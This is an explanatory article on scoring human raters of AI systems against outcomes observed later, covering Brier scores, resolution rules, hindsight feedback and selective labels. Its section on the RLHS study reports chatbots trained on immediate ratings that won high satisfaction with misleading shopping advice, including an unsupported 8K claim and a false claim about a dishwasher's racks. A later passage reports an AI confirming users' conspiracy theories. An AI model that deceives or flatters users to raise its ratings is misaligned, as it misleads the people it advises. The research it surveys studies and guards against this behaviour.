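# Scoring human raters against outcomes that are observed later

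## What it means to score a rater by what happens later

Companies that build AI systems pay people, called raters (much of the literature writes "annotators" or "labellers"), to judge what those systems produce. Each thing a rater judges is an item. Some judgements are matters of taste, such as which of two short poems reads better, but others include a claim that can be checked later. For example, a rater might approve an answer that predicts a supplier will deliver by the end of March because the rater believes the prediction is right. In April, anyone with access to the warehouse records can check whether it was. Scoring raters against outcomes means recording the results of such checks for each rater and using that record to decide whose judgements to trust, adjust or reward.

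Weather forecasters have been scored against later outcomes since the mid-twentieth century, and researchers have scored political forecasters this way since the 1980s. Scoring people who rate AI systems this way is still largely a proposal, though other fields have tested most parts of the method.

### How judgements become training data

Developers usually train a model on human judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides this process into four steps. First, raters rank several answers to the same prompt by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several raters judged the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, perhaps by majority vote. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings, so that it can score answers no human has seen. Finally, the developer uses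 an optimisation procedure to adjust the language model until its answers score higher. Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the rankings, but they depend on the raters just as much.

Raters can give each answer a mark, say from 1 to 5, or they can compare answers. Developers mostly train on comparisons, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, and even where raters report how strongly they prefer one answer, the training often keeps only the fact that A beat B. A standard reward model gives the two answers numbers r_A and r_B, and training tunes these so that the formula

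$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

matches the raters' choices. Equal numbers mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means that raters pick A about 88% of the time.

The formula does not take into account whether an answer is true. If raters pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 88% of the time, the wrong answer's score will be 2 higher, and the next step of training will push the language model towards confident wrong answers. Even careful raters can choose a wrong answer. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just the best of those shown, and all of them may be incorrect.

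The choice of raters can also change the data a good deal. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, analysed two RLHF datasets and found that removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The analysis doesn't show which verdict was right, because there was no later event to compare the harm verdicts with.

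### A supplier, a hundred raters and a wait of ninety days

Suppose a company's purchasing staff use an AI adviser. On 31 December the adviser makes a batch of statements such as "this supplier will deliver by 31 March". The adviser's developer shows them to 100 raters, who each give a probability between 0 and 1 that each statement will turn out true. The outcomes are known 90 days later. In ordinary RLHF, raters would only say which of two answers is better. The developer asks for probabilities instead because a choice alone doesn't include a degree of confidence that can be checked.

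| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable feedback | A judgement that a later observation can show to be right or wrong | "0.8 that this supplier delivers by 31 March" |
| Preference | A judgement of which answer the rater likes better, which no later observation can refute | "The second answer has a friendlier tone" |
| Outcome, or ground truth | What someone later observes and takes as the correct answer to an item | The goods reached the warehouse on 27 March |
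| Resolution | The act of deciding what the outcome was, by rules that the organiser fixed in advance | A clerk applies the rule "full order, signed for by midnight on 31 March" and enters "true" |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies | Of 50 deliveries that a rater called 70% likely, 35 arrive on time |
| Discrimination | The ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not | A rater gives 0.9 to the suppliers who deliver and 0.3 to those who fail |
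| Label noise | Errors in the judgements that serve as training data | Most raters mark a statement as true, and the goods never come |

Whether feedback is verifiable or a matter of preference depends on the rater's role. Coyne distinguishes three roles: raters may extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, supply evidence about some fact, or hold a kind of authority to decide how the system should behave. Only a rater who supplies evidence can be shown wrong by a later event, such as a delivery lorry failing to appear. A rater who finds an answer too blunt for a customer may disagree with the designers or the public, but no later event will settle that disagreement.

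Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse, but the difference matters for almost any use of a rater's record. If 70% of suppliers deliver and Ana gives every supplier a 0.7 probability of delivering, she is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the suppliers that will deliver from those that won't. Ben gives 0.6 to every supplier that goes on to deliver and 0.4 to every one that doesn't. He discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated, because everything he calls 60% likely happens. The Brier score is a common way to combine both qualities in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Ana scores 0.21 and Ben 0.16. A developer who knows Ben's record can also correct his reports easily by reading his 0.6 as "yes", but no similar adjustment helps with Ana's because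 she gives every supplier the same number.

### Scoring, correcting, replacing

Suppose a rater gave 0.9 to a statement and the supplier failed. The developer can do several things with that fact.

A developer can use the later outcome in three ways. The first is to score the rater. A Brier score of 0.81, for example, goes into the rater's record, and once the record is long enough, it affects the rater's pay or the weight given to their later judgements. The second is to correct the rater's reports. If only 75% of the statements that the rater put at 0.9 came true, the developer reads the next 0.9 as 0.75. The third is to replace the label, discarding the rater's 0.9 and training on the outcome itself.

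Replacement gives the cleanest label, but it works only for items whose outcomes are already known. If every item resolved quickly and cheaply, there would be little reason to keep records on raters. Scores and corrections can also be used for items whose outcomes are pending or will never be known, but this assumes that a rater's habits carry over to those items, which needs separate evidence.

Replacement is also the approach that published AI work has taken furthest. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 5,120 questions about events. The model read only news from before a cut-off date and gave a probability. A separate model with access to later news determined what had happened, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the first model had given to the actual result. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the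 model's Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Answering 0.5 to every question scores 0.25, so the untrained model had done only slightly better than that. Nobody had to wait for the outcomes, because the events were already over when training began.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did wait for outcomes in *FutureWorld*, but only for a day. Their system collects forecasts from an AI agent at 20:00, looks up the results at 20:30 the next evening, fills in the missing rewards and updates the model. It does not score a question if the source has not yet published a usable result. Both projects score machines rather than human raters, so neither addresses what a person's record is worth.

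### From rain forecasts to tournaments

Glenn Brier was a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau when many scoring systems let forecasters improve their scores more by learning how the scoring worked than by studying the weather. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he proposed the squared-difference formula because it gave forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. Later writers call a formula with this property a proper scoring rule.

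The paper works through ten actual rain forecasts, which score 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who had said 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42. These figures are twice what the modern version gives because Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain" together. The Bureau's short-range section had used the score for several months by then, with some complaints. Brier attributed these partly to disillusionment, since the forecasters had found out how rarely they could predict rain with any confidence. The paper also includes the idea of correcting forecasts as well as scoring them. A comparison of 85 forecasts with the observed frequency of rain suggested that the forecaster should adjust the scale.

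Researchers began scoring political forecasts later. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about fundamentals, which raised the question of what "expert" meant. Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions and checking them. Between 2011 and 2015 the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran forecasting tournaments in which thousands of volunteers put probabilities on geopolitical questions and organisers scored them with Brier's formula. Much of what researchers know about finding, training and combining good human forecasters comes from these tournaments.

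Machines have since caught up on questions of this type. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. By November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported that they equal or beat top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. A developer who only wants the best available probability for the supplier may do well to ask a machine. The stronger reason to keep records on human raters is that their judgements go into training data on many other matters, where it would help to know which raters to believe.

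Rain forecasts can be checked within hours, but many other judgments can't be checked so soon, or at all. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) discuss reviews of products, papers and grant proposals, where raters have little reason to make an effort and some reason to be nice. They note that comparing reports with later facts works for stocks and weather but fails elsewhere for several reasons. There may be no objective outcome, or nobody may publish it. Raters may influence the outcome themselves, as when a member of an admissions committee vetoes a candidate, ensuring that the candidate is never admitted. Outcomes may also come "too far in the future to provide effective incentives". They propose peer prediction, which scores a rater by how well the rater's report predicts another rater's. Peer prediction is one example of a proxy, a stand-in for the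 outcome that is available sooner.

The supplier example has two of these problems. The first is that if the company cancels its orders with the suppliers that raters doubted, nobody learns whether those suppliers would have delivered. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. The second is delay. Lambert writes that a typical contract for preference data might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, though larger contracts vary a good deal. On that timetable, the work would end about seven weeks before the first day's statements resolved, and the developer might well have moved on to a newer model by then. Lambert also stresses that preference data is most useful when the answers come from the model in training or a close relative. A label that arrives after 90 days may therefore have lost much of its value,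 but a rater's score stays useful for as long as the rater keeps working.

### What developers have published

No AI developer appears to have published a pipeline that scores its human raters on delayed outcomes. The closest thing to a systematic check is *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), which surveys the public documents behind six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. A few early projects reported screening raters by their agreement with the developers. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after comparing their rankings and their flagging of sensitive content with its own researchers' judgements. Anthropic's early project, however, did not filter workers on agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. Later documents contain little or nothing about screening.

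This is weak evidence about what developers do in private. Lambert calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and a company that had found a good way to rank its raters would have commercial reasons not to publish it.

Some related practices are public. Organisers of rating work often mix in known-answer questions, also called golden questions, which can be scored immediately. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes an experiment in which 90 online workers received a bonus of half their base pay only if they got all such questions right. The "known" answers were the ones on which a reward model was nearly certain, so the bonus in effect rewarded agreement with the model's estimate of human preference. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) uses the Brier and logarithmic scores to train automated raters.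 The target there is also preferences, in the form of a distribution, and another AI model supplied most of the labels.

The closest system in daily use is Community Notes, where contributors write and rate corrections to posts on X (formerly Twitter). Under the 2024 rules in Community Notes' *Contributor scores*, a rating counts towards the rater's helpfulness score only if the rater gave it before the note received its status, and helpfulness scores affect how much weight a contributor's ratings get. Social Media Today reported that new contributors had to build up a record of such ratings before they could write notes. But contributors' ratings, including the rater's own, determine the status against which the rater is scored, so the outcome lacks the independence that Miller and colleagues warned was needed.

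The method thus uses several established practices: scoring forecasters by outcomes, screening raters with known answers, and fitting reward models to comparisons. Training forecasting models on resolved events is newer but has published results. These practices still have to be combined, by scoring the people who judge an AI system's statements against later outcomes and using the scores to shape the data that trains the system. They may not fit together perfectly, because tournament forecasters volunteered and answered questions written to have clear outcomes, whereas raters are paid to judge statements that an AI system wrote for a user who wanted advice.

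## Sorting feedback into what can and cannot be checked

A rater who marks an AI adviser's answer as good has usually judged several things at once: whether the facts are right, the prediction is likely, the advice is worth following and the answer reads well. Scoring the rater requires separating these judgements, because they are checked against different outcomes and some have no outcome to check against.

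Sorting starts by rewriting the judgement as a sentence the rater would stand behind. "Good answer" might become "Norvik, the supplier it recommends, will deliver by 31 March". The developer then asks these questions about the sentence, in order, and stops at the first yes:

1. Does a record already exist that settles it? If so, it is a factual claim.
2. Will a single event by a known date settle it? If so, it is a forecast.
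3. Does it say that users will do better by following the advice than they would have done otherwise? If so, it is about the consequences of advice.
4. Would the developer trust someone with more time or information over the rater? If so, the rater is in effect predicting a later and more careful judgement.
5. If every answer so far is no, the sentence expresses a preference.

| Kind of judgement | Example | What counts as the outcome | How long it takes |
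|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claim | "Norvik's quality certificate is current" | The entry in the certifier's register | Minutes to hours |
| Forecast | "Norvik will deliver by 31 March" | A signed delivery note, or none by midnight | 90 days from 31 December |
| Consequence of advice | "Switching to Norvik will reduce your delays" | Delays among buyers who got this advice, compared with similar buyers who did not | Weeks to months after the buyers act |
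| Later judgement | "Your purchasing manager would approve this after reading the contract" | The manager's verdict after a set time with the contract | Minutes to days |
| Preference | "The second answer has a friendlier tone" | None | It never arrives |

Preference is the leftover category, so judgements that can be checked but are tedious to check tend to end up there. For example, a rater's complaint that an answer "feels overconfident" is a forecast, even though it sounds like taste, if the rater means that fewer than nine in ten of the adviser's "certain" statements will come true. The developer can check that forecast by counting how many do.

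### Taking apart "this answer is better"

Suppose the purchasing staff ask the adviser on 31 December who should supply 2,000 pump housings. Answer A reads: "Order from Norvik. Its quality certificate is current and it will deliver by 31 March. Go ahead today." Answer B recommends staying with the present supplier, which is slower but familiar. A rater prefers A.

The certificate is easy to deal with, because a clerk can look it up. For the delivery, the developer asks the rater three more questions. How likely is Norvik to deliver on time? The rater says 0.8. On a scale from −10 to 10, how much better is A if Norvik does deliver on time? The rater says 6. And if Norvik is late? The rater says −8, because a late delivery would stop the production line. If *p* is the probability of a punctual delivery, A's overall lead is

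$$6p - 8(1-p)$$

At *p* = 0.8 the lead is 3.2, which agrees with the rater's choice of A. But suppose only 55% of the statements the rater has given a probability of 0.8 came true. At *p* = 0.55 the lead is −0.3, so B is slightly better by the rater's own values.

Only the 0.8 can be checked, and the delivery note will help to score it. The 6 and the −8 reflect how this rater weighs a punctual delivery against a stopped production line, along with anything else they liked or disliked about the answers, and no delivery note can prove them wrong. If both of these numbers had been positive, the rater would have preferred A whether or not the goods came, so correcting the forecast could not have changed the choice.

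This takes more of the rater's time than a click does, and people may find the conditional questions hard to answer consistently. It makes most sense for answers where a wrong forecast could reverse the choice. Here the choice reverses when *p* falls below 8/14, or about 0.57.

### The consequences of advice

A delivery note can show whether Norvik delivered, but not whether the company was right to switch to it. That depends on what the previous supplier would have done, which nobody will see. Checking the consequences of advice therefore requires a comparison group.

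In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran such a comparison with 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a control group chatted with it about hobbies. About 95% answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, about 75% reported following the advice, and their well-being improved more than that of people who ignored it.

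Those figures alone are not enough to confirm a rater's prediction that the advice would help. People in the hobby group who followed the chatbot's suggestions improved at least as much, and overall the two groups' well-being did not differ at follow-up. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who were ready to change something in their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better anyway.

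Asking users how they feel is quicker, but their answers can depend on when they are asked. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment in which an AI that sought a relationship with its users put them in a better mood during conversations than one that avoided it. After a month, the researchers found no gain in psychosocial health, measured with questionnaires on loneliness, depression and similar matters.

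Waiting doesn't always help either, because users may never notice that something went wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI had distorted users' beliefs or actions. In a small number of cases, users sent partners or relatives messages the AI had drafted and then regretted it. In others, users came to believe conspiracy theories that the AI had confirmed, and most still believed them after acting on them. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings fell below the usual level where people regretted their actions, but stayed high where people had adopted false beliefs. The researchers could identify many of the regretted actions only because users came back and complained, so the real number is probably higher.

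### Asking raters after the result is known

If immediate ratings are misleading, a developer could show raters the outcome before asking for a rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated outcomes in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation).

Their explanation of the problem starts from what a rater is estimating. Let *z* be the rater's state of mind after reading the AI's answer, *s* the actual state of the world, and *U*(*s*, *z*) how well a user with that state of mind will do in that world. An immediate rating estimates

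$$E_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[U(s,z)]$$

where *b* is the rater's belief about the world. The AI's answer affects *z*, and through it *b*, so training can raise the rating by making the rater too optimistic. A hindsight rating replaces *b* with outcomes drawn from a separate model of the world, which does not take the AI's answer as input. Flattering descriptions then no longer improve the predicted outcome. The answer can still change what the user decides to do, but that is what advice is for.

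The paper also bounds the error from ending observation early. If rewards lie within a range *R* and each further step counts γ times as much as the one before, then the difference between two ways of advising, as measured over *N* steps, is off by at most γ^(N+1)R/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, the error after forty steps is at most 0.13*R*. With γ = 0.99, the bound after forty steps is about 66*R*, which is too loose to be useful, so advice whose effects matter for years must be observed for a long time.

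The main test used a chatbot as a shopping adviser. In each session a customer considers three products of one type, such as televisions. The chatbot has a table of their features, which the customer can't see. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some sessions also wants the lowest price. True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase doesn't meet the requirement. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, paying $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest one costs $1,438 gives 0.77.

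Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons for training, with a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, playing the customer. It talked to two versions of the chatbot, decided what to buy and judged which gave better service. In ordinary RLHF it rated them right after the conversations, while in the hindsight method it first learned whether its purchase met the requirement.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction with the smaller model, Llama-2-7B, rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. After a similar training run, the same model recommended a $1,010 television in one session as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although its table did not give that television's resolution. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction reached only 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18.

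The researchers then recruited 200 people and gave each one of ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a chatbot trained with ordinary RLHF and ten used one trained with RLHS. Participants asked about features and prices, received replies the chatbots had generated in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

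| Measure | Ordinary RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (rate of returning the purchase) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer with only the immediate ratings would have judged the two chatbots equal, or chosen the one that left people worse off. The RLHF chatbot's immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility, so even a careful look at which sessions people liked would not have revealed the problem.

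An important limit of the study is that a language model simulated both the outcomes and the feedback during training. This seems to have worked for shopping, because the model's preferred store matched the human majority in all ten scenarios of a separate check, with 30 people per scenario. But a shop with a complete table of features is unusually easy to simulate. A developer would have no such table for predicting whether Norvik's lorry will arrive. Another limit is that the 200 participants were spending imaginary money to meet requirements that the researchers had given them.

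RLHS also changes when raters are asked, but not how they are scored. The drop from a person's first rating to their second could be useful to include in a rater's record, since it measures how far the answer misled them. Liang and colleagues did not use it that way, and they could not have built up a record with only one scenario per person.

### When the outcome is a more careful judgement

Some questions will not be settled by a later event, but more work would give a better answer. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, the code page for a project by Oxford researchers and the research organisation Ought, gives the example of a blog headline about a city council voting unanimously to impeach its mayor. A reader can quickly guess whether the headline is true but needs research to be sure. For such questions, a developer can treat the careful answer as the outcome and score quick answers against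 it.

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018), the project's report, describes an attempt to collect both kinds of answer from the same people. In one task, participants judged numerical comparisons, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. They gave a probability within 15 seconds, could revise it during the next 60 seconds, and then had another 180 seconds for a final answer. In the other task, they judged statements by US politicians and journalists, with access to a search engine and longer limits of 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The researchers gathered about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people.

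They then tested how well algorithms could predict the slow answers, again measuring error as an average squared difference, this time between the predicted and actual slow answers. On the numerical questions, always predicting 50% gave an error of 0.138. The best method reached 0.098 when it could learn from all the slow answers in the training data, and 0.112 when the researchers hid all but about 3% of them. Training mostly on quick answers thus preserved about two-thirds of the improvement while needing far fewer slow answers. On the political statements, the best method reached only 0.123, against 0.137 for always predicting 50%.

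Evans and colleagues nevertheless considered their dataset a poor test. Slow answers were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer in each task, and the data could not rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were equally skilled. On the numerical questions, the method that was most accurate when given all the data ignored who had given each answer. These results are discouraging for ranking raters from a few quick judgements, although longer records might show differences that these could not.

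The results also show that a careful judgement can differ from the truth. One method predicted that everyone would reach the correct answer with complete confidence. Its error on the political statements was 0.242, much worse than always predicting 50%, because people remained unsure or were wrong even after six minutes of research. A rater scored against an expert's considered verdict therefore gains by predicting that verdict even where it is wrong. Many supposed facts call for the same caution. The "true" answers for the political statements came from professional fact-checkers, whose verdicts, Evans and colleagues note, could themselves be treated as especially slow expert judgements.

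In the supplier example, the developer might pick 50 answers at random and have the purchasing manager spend half an hour on each. Raters would state the probability that the manager will approve each answer, and the developer would score those probabilities against her decisions. This would take days, whereas a delivery forecast takes 90 days to check. The method also works for partly subjective questions. The Oxford project tried asking researchers how useful a paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

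### Monitoring preferences

A developer can check whether a rater is paying attention even when the rater is giving a preference, which has no outcome to score against. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing this. In an expert check, a senior rater judges some of the same items and the developer counts how often the two raters agree. In a self-consistency check, the developer shows the rater some items twice and counts how often the rater makes the same choice.

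Their model assumes that a rater treats a share η of items with care and flips a coin on the rest. The chances of agreement are then

$$P(\text{agrees with expert}) = \frac{1 + \bar{c}\,\eta}{2}, \qquad P(\text{agrees with self}) = \frac{1 + (1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

Here δ/2 is the chance that a careful rater contradicts their own earlier choice. The quantity *c̄* is the average of 4(*p* − ½)(*p*ₑ − ½), where *p* is the chance that a careful rater prefers the first answer and *p*ₑ is the chance that the expert does. This average is close to zero when most comparisons are close calls.

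Suppose both chances are 0.7 on every item, so *c̄* is 0.16. A perfectly careful rater then agrees with the expert only 58% of the time, against 50% for someone flipping a coin, and it takes many items to tell them apart. If careful raters repeat their own choices 90% of the time, against 50% for someone flipping a coin, δ is 0.2. In the paper's error bounds, the number of items needed for a given precision grows with the inverse square of *c̄* for the expert check and of 1 − δ for the self-consistency check, so the expert check needs about 25 times as many items in this example. The self-consistency check has the smaller error bound whenever 1 − δ is at least as large as *c̄*.

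Real preference data contain many close calls. Liu and colleagues calculated how many items per rater even an ideal expert check would need on four datasets, and on three of them it would need between 100 and 500. If a rater judges 1,000 items a week and the developer checks quality weekly, the expert would have to redo a large part of the work. The check would need far fewer items on the fourth dataset, where most choices were clear. Liu and colleagues also find that pay rising steadily with the agreement rate comes closer to the ideal contract than a single pass-or-fail bonus.

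Self-consistency measures only how careful a rater is, though, and it misses some kinds of carelessness. The model treats careless raters as choosing at random, but a tired rater may instead choose by habit. Someone who always picks the answer on the left will pass a self-consistency check. The developer can catch this by swapping the answers' positions the second time, but swapping won't catch someone who always picks the longer answer or remembers their earlier choice.

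Removing inconsistent raters is not neutral either. In the analysis by Ghafouri and colleagues, it changed the harm verdicts. If the raters who remain have different tastes from those removed, the developer has changed whose preferences count.

### Could the checkable parts crowd out the rest?

A developer who sorts feedback this way will have clear scores for certificates and delivery dates, but much weaker evidence about whether an answer was considerate or addressed what the user really wanted. Raters who know which parts count towards their record may focus on those parts. The developer may also give the well-measured parts more weight in training, and the AI system may then improve on them and get worse at the rest.

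In one example from the RLHS experiments, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot told the customer that only the $950 model did. The customer bought it and was satisfied, because its racks were adjustable and nothing in the feedback revealed that the cheaper model had them too. The customer's experience could not expose the chatbot's false claim about the model they didn't buy. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of partial hindsight, which shows customers only the result of their own choice.

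But the usual alternative, training on immediate ratings, has its own distortions. In the same shop, it produced satisfied customers but a true utility of −0.71. Training on the checkable part also did not make the model less truthful elsewhere. After training on shopping alone, the hindsight version of Llama-3-8B improved from 0.44 to 0.50 on average in the TrustLLM benchmark's hallucination tests, which measure how often a model avoids making things up. The version trained on immediate feedback scored 0.43. These tests also mostly have right answers, so they can't show whether tact or attention to the user's aims suffered. We would need separate evidence to know whether a rater's skill carries over to such matters.

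The objection is therefore a reason to watch what the checks leave out, not to stop checking. In the dishwasher case, the remedy is to show customers the features of all three products before they rate the service. For the parts that no outcome can settle, the developer can keep the rater's preferences as separate labels and fix their weight in training before any outcomes arrive. For the Norvik answer, the developer would keep the rater's 6 and −8 even after the delivery note shows whether the forecast was right.

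## Defining the outcome and choosing which items to check

A delivery note can settle whether Norvik delivered only if everyone agreed beforehand on what counts as delivery. Suppose the adviser had written, "Norvik is dependable and should get the housings to you in good time for spring." A rater gives this a 0.8 probability of coming true. On 31 March the warehouse holds 1,900 of the 2,000 housings, and the rest arrive on 4 April. The rater can reasonably claim that the statement came true, and the developer can reasonably disagree.

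### Writing an item that resolves

To score the 0.8, the developer needs a statement that a clerk could resolve without asking anyone what it meant. For the Norvik order, the rules might look like this:

| Part of the item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Event | Norvik delivers all 2,000 pump housings to the company's main warehouse |
| Deadline | Midnight on 31 March, warehouse time |
| Source | The signed delivery note, even if the stock system disagrees with it |
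| Edge cases | A part delivery counts as false. Housings that arrive on time but turn out to be faulty count as true |
| Voiding | No score if the company cancels for reasons of its own. If it cancels because Norvik has announced a delay, the item resolves as false |
| Closing time | Only answers with a time stamp before 18:00 on 31 December count |

The source needs a tie-break rule because even a good source can contradict itself. *Forecasting Newsletter* (2021) mentions a dispute on the betting site Polymarket over how many planets astronomers had discovered outside the solar system, where the agreed source pointed to two different numbers. Organisers may notice such gaps only once money is at stake. *Who Predicted 2022*, an account of a contest with 508 entries, reports that a participant pointed out flaws in the resolution criteria after the prize emails had gone out. A developer can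 find some of these gaps earlier by inventing a few outcomes that would be hard to resolve and asking two people to resolve each one separately.

Voiding an item whenever its order is cancelled would remove many failures from the record, since companies often cancel orders because the supplier is already in trouble. Raters who trusted bad suppliers would then look better than they should.

The closing time is meant to keep out raters who already know the result. If the housings arrive on 10 March, anyone who answers on 15 March may have heard about it. Community Notes applies a similar cut-off to its ratings. A rater whose brother drives for Norvik could learn the result before the closing time, so the developer should also ask about such connections and exclude those raters from the item. The clerk who resolves the item shouldn't see the raters' answers, since they might affect how the clerk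 reads a smudged date.

The choice of rule can matter as much as its clarity. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports replications, or repeat tests with new evidence, of claims from 164 published papers. The team used 13 criteria for success, though not every criterion suited every paper, and success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the criterion. A forecaster who gave every paper a 0.5 probability of replicating would look well calibrated under the most common criterion, which 49.3% of papers met, but far too optimistic under the strictest.

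No list of edge cases is complete. Tyner and colleagues ask how a team today should repeat a 2009 study that showed Americans material about President Obama. The team could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, depending on what the original claim was about. Teams can handle such cases by naming someone in advance to decide them before seeing any results.

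### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Even a well-written item can resolve wrongly. A clerk may misread a date, a fact-checker may miss a source, or a register may still list a certificate that the certifier has withdrawn.

Suppose a clerk enters the wrong result for 5% of items, at random. A rater who always knows the truth and answers 0 or 1 accordingly then gets a Brier score of 0.05 instead of 0, while a rater who answers 0.5 to everything still gets 0.25. The errors cut the gap between the two raters by a fifth, from 0.25 to 0.20, and they worsen scores most for raters who were confident and right.

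A second resolver can show how common such errors are. The developer gives another clerk a random sample of the same items and hides the first clerk's entries. If both clerks make mistakes independently at the same rate *e*, they will disagree on a share *d* = 2*e*(1 − *e*) of the items, so the developer can work back from the disagreements:

$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2d}}{2}$$

If the two clerks disagree on 19 of 200 items, the disagreement rate *d* is 0.095 and each clerk's error rate *e* is 0.05. A third person can then investigate those 19 items. Both clerks will be wrong on only about one item in 400.

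This depends on the clerks making separate mistakes. If both read the same mistyped delivery note, they will agree on the wrong answer, so it is better for the second clerk to use a different source, such as a count of the shelves. Even then, clerks can disagree more because a rule is missing than because they are careless. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes a project in which at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers, choosing their own methods. Only 74% of the analyses led to the same conclusion as the original paper.

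Replications can also be wrong. Suppose a replication has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect and a 2.5% chance of finding one in the expected direction where none exists. If a claim had even odds of being true beforehand, a successful replication raises its probability to about 97%, and a failed one lowers it to about 9%. The 9% may be too low in practice, because researchers usually plan a replication around the size of the original effect, and smaller effects are easier to miss. The median effect in the replications by Tyner and colleagues was 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. A successful replication can also mislead, because it may use the same faulty measure as the original study.

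The statistician Andrew Gelman raised a related worry in his blog post *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019), a call for forecasters. He was uneasy about declaring any replication a success or a failure, because a claim can be true even when a study offers no good evidence for it. An organiser can avoid part of this problem by asking whether the replication will find a statistically significant effect in the same direction, which has a definite answer even if the truth of the claim remains unsettled. The forecaster's record then measures skill at predicting replications, which is close but not identical to skill at judging claims.

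### Outcomes that nobody sees

With selective labels, some items have no outcome to record. For example, a supplier that the rater rejects gets no order, so there is no delivery note.

Suppose two branches of the company consider the same 100 suppliers, 60 of which would deliver on time. Each branch orders only from the suppliers its own rater approves. Carla, the rater at one branch, rejects any supplier she has doubts about, while Dev, the rater at the other, tries to judge each supplier on its merits.

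| | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers approved | 20 | 60 |
| Approved suppliers that deliver | 19 | 51 |
| Accuracy that the company can see | 95% | 85% |
| Suppliers rejected | 80 | 40 |
| Rejected suppliers that would have failed | 39 | 31 |
| Accuracy over all 100 suppliers | 58% | 82% |

Carla would have been right slightly more often if she had approved every supplier, since 60 of the 100 verdicts would then have been correct, yet she appears to be the better rater by ten points. The company can't discover her 41 mistaken rejections from its delivery notes, however many years it collects them, because rejected suppliers make no deliveries.

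Outcomes can also be missing for items that nobody rejected. *Forecasting Social Science* analysed all 100 projects that researchers posted on a prediction platform between 2020 and 2024, but had results for only 66 of them. If researchers are slower to report disappointing results, forecasters who expect every treatment to work will look more accurate than they are.

### Checking at random

The remedy is to give every item, including the rejected ones, some chance of being checked, and to record that chance. The company might roll a ten-sided die for each supplier that Carla rejects and place a small trial order if it lands on 1. Approved suppliers are then checked with probability 1.0 and rejected suppliers with probability 0.1.

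The developer divides each checked item's score by its checking probability. If *s*ᵢ is the score on item *i*, πᵢ is the probability of checking it and *n* is the number of all items, checked or not, the estimated average score is

$$\hat{S} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{checked}} \frac{s_i}{\pi_i}$$

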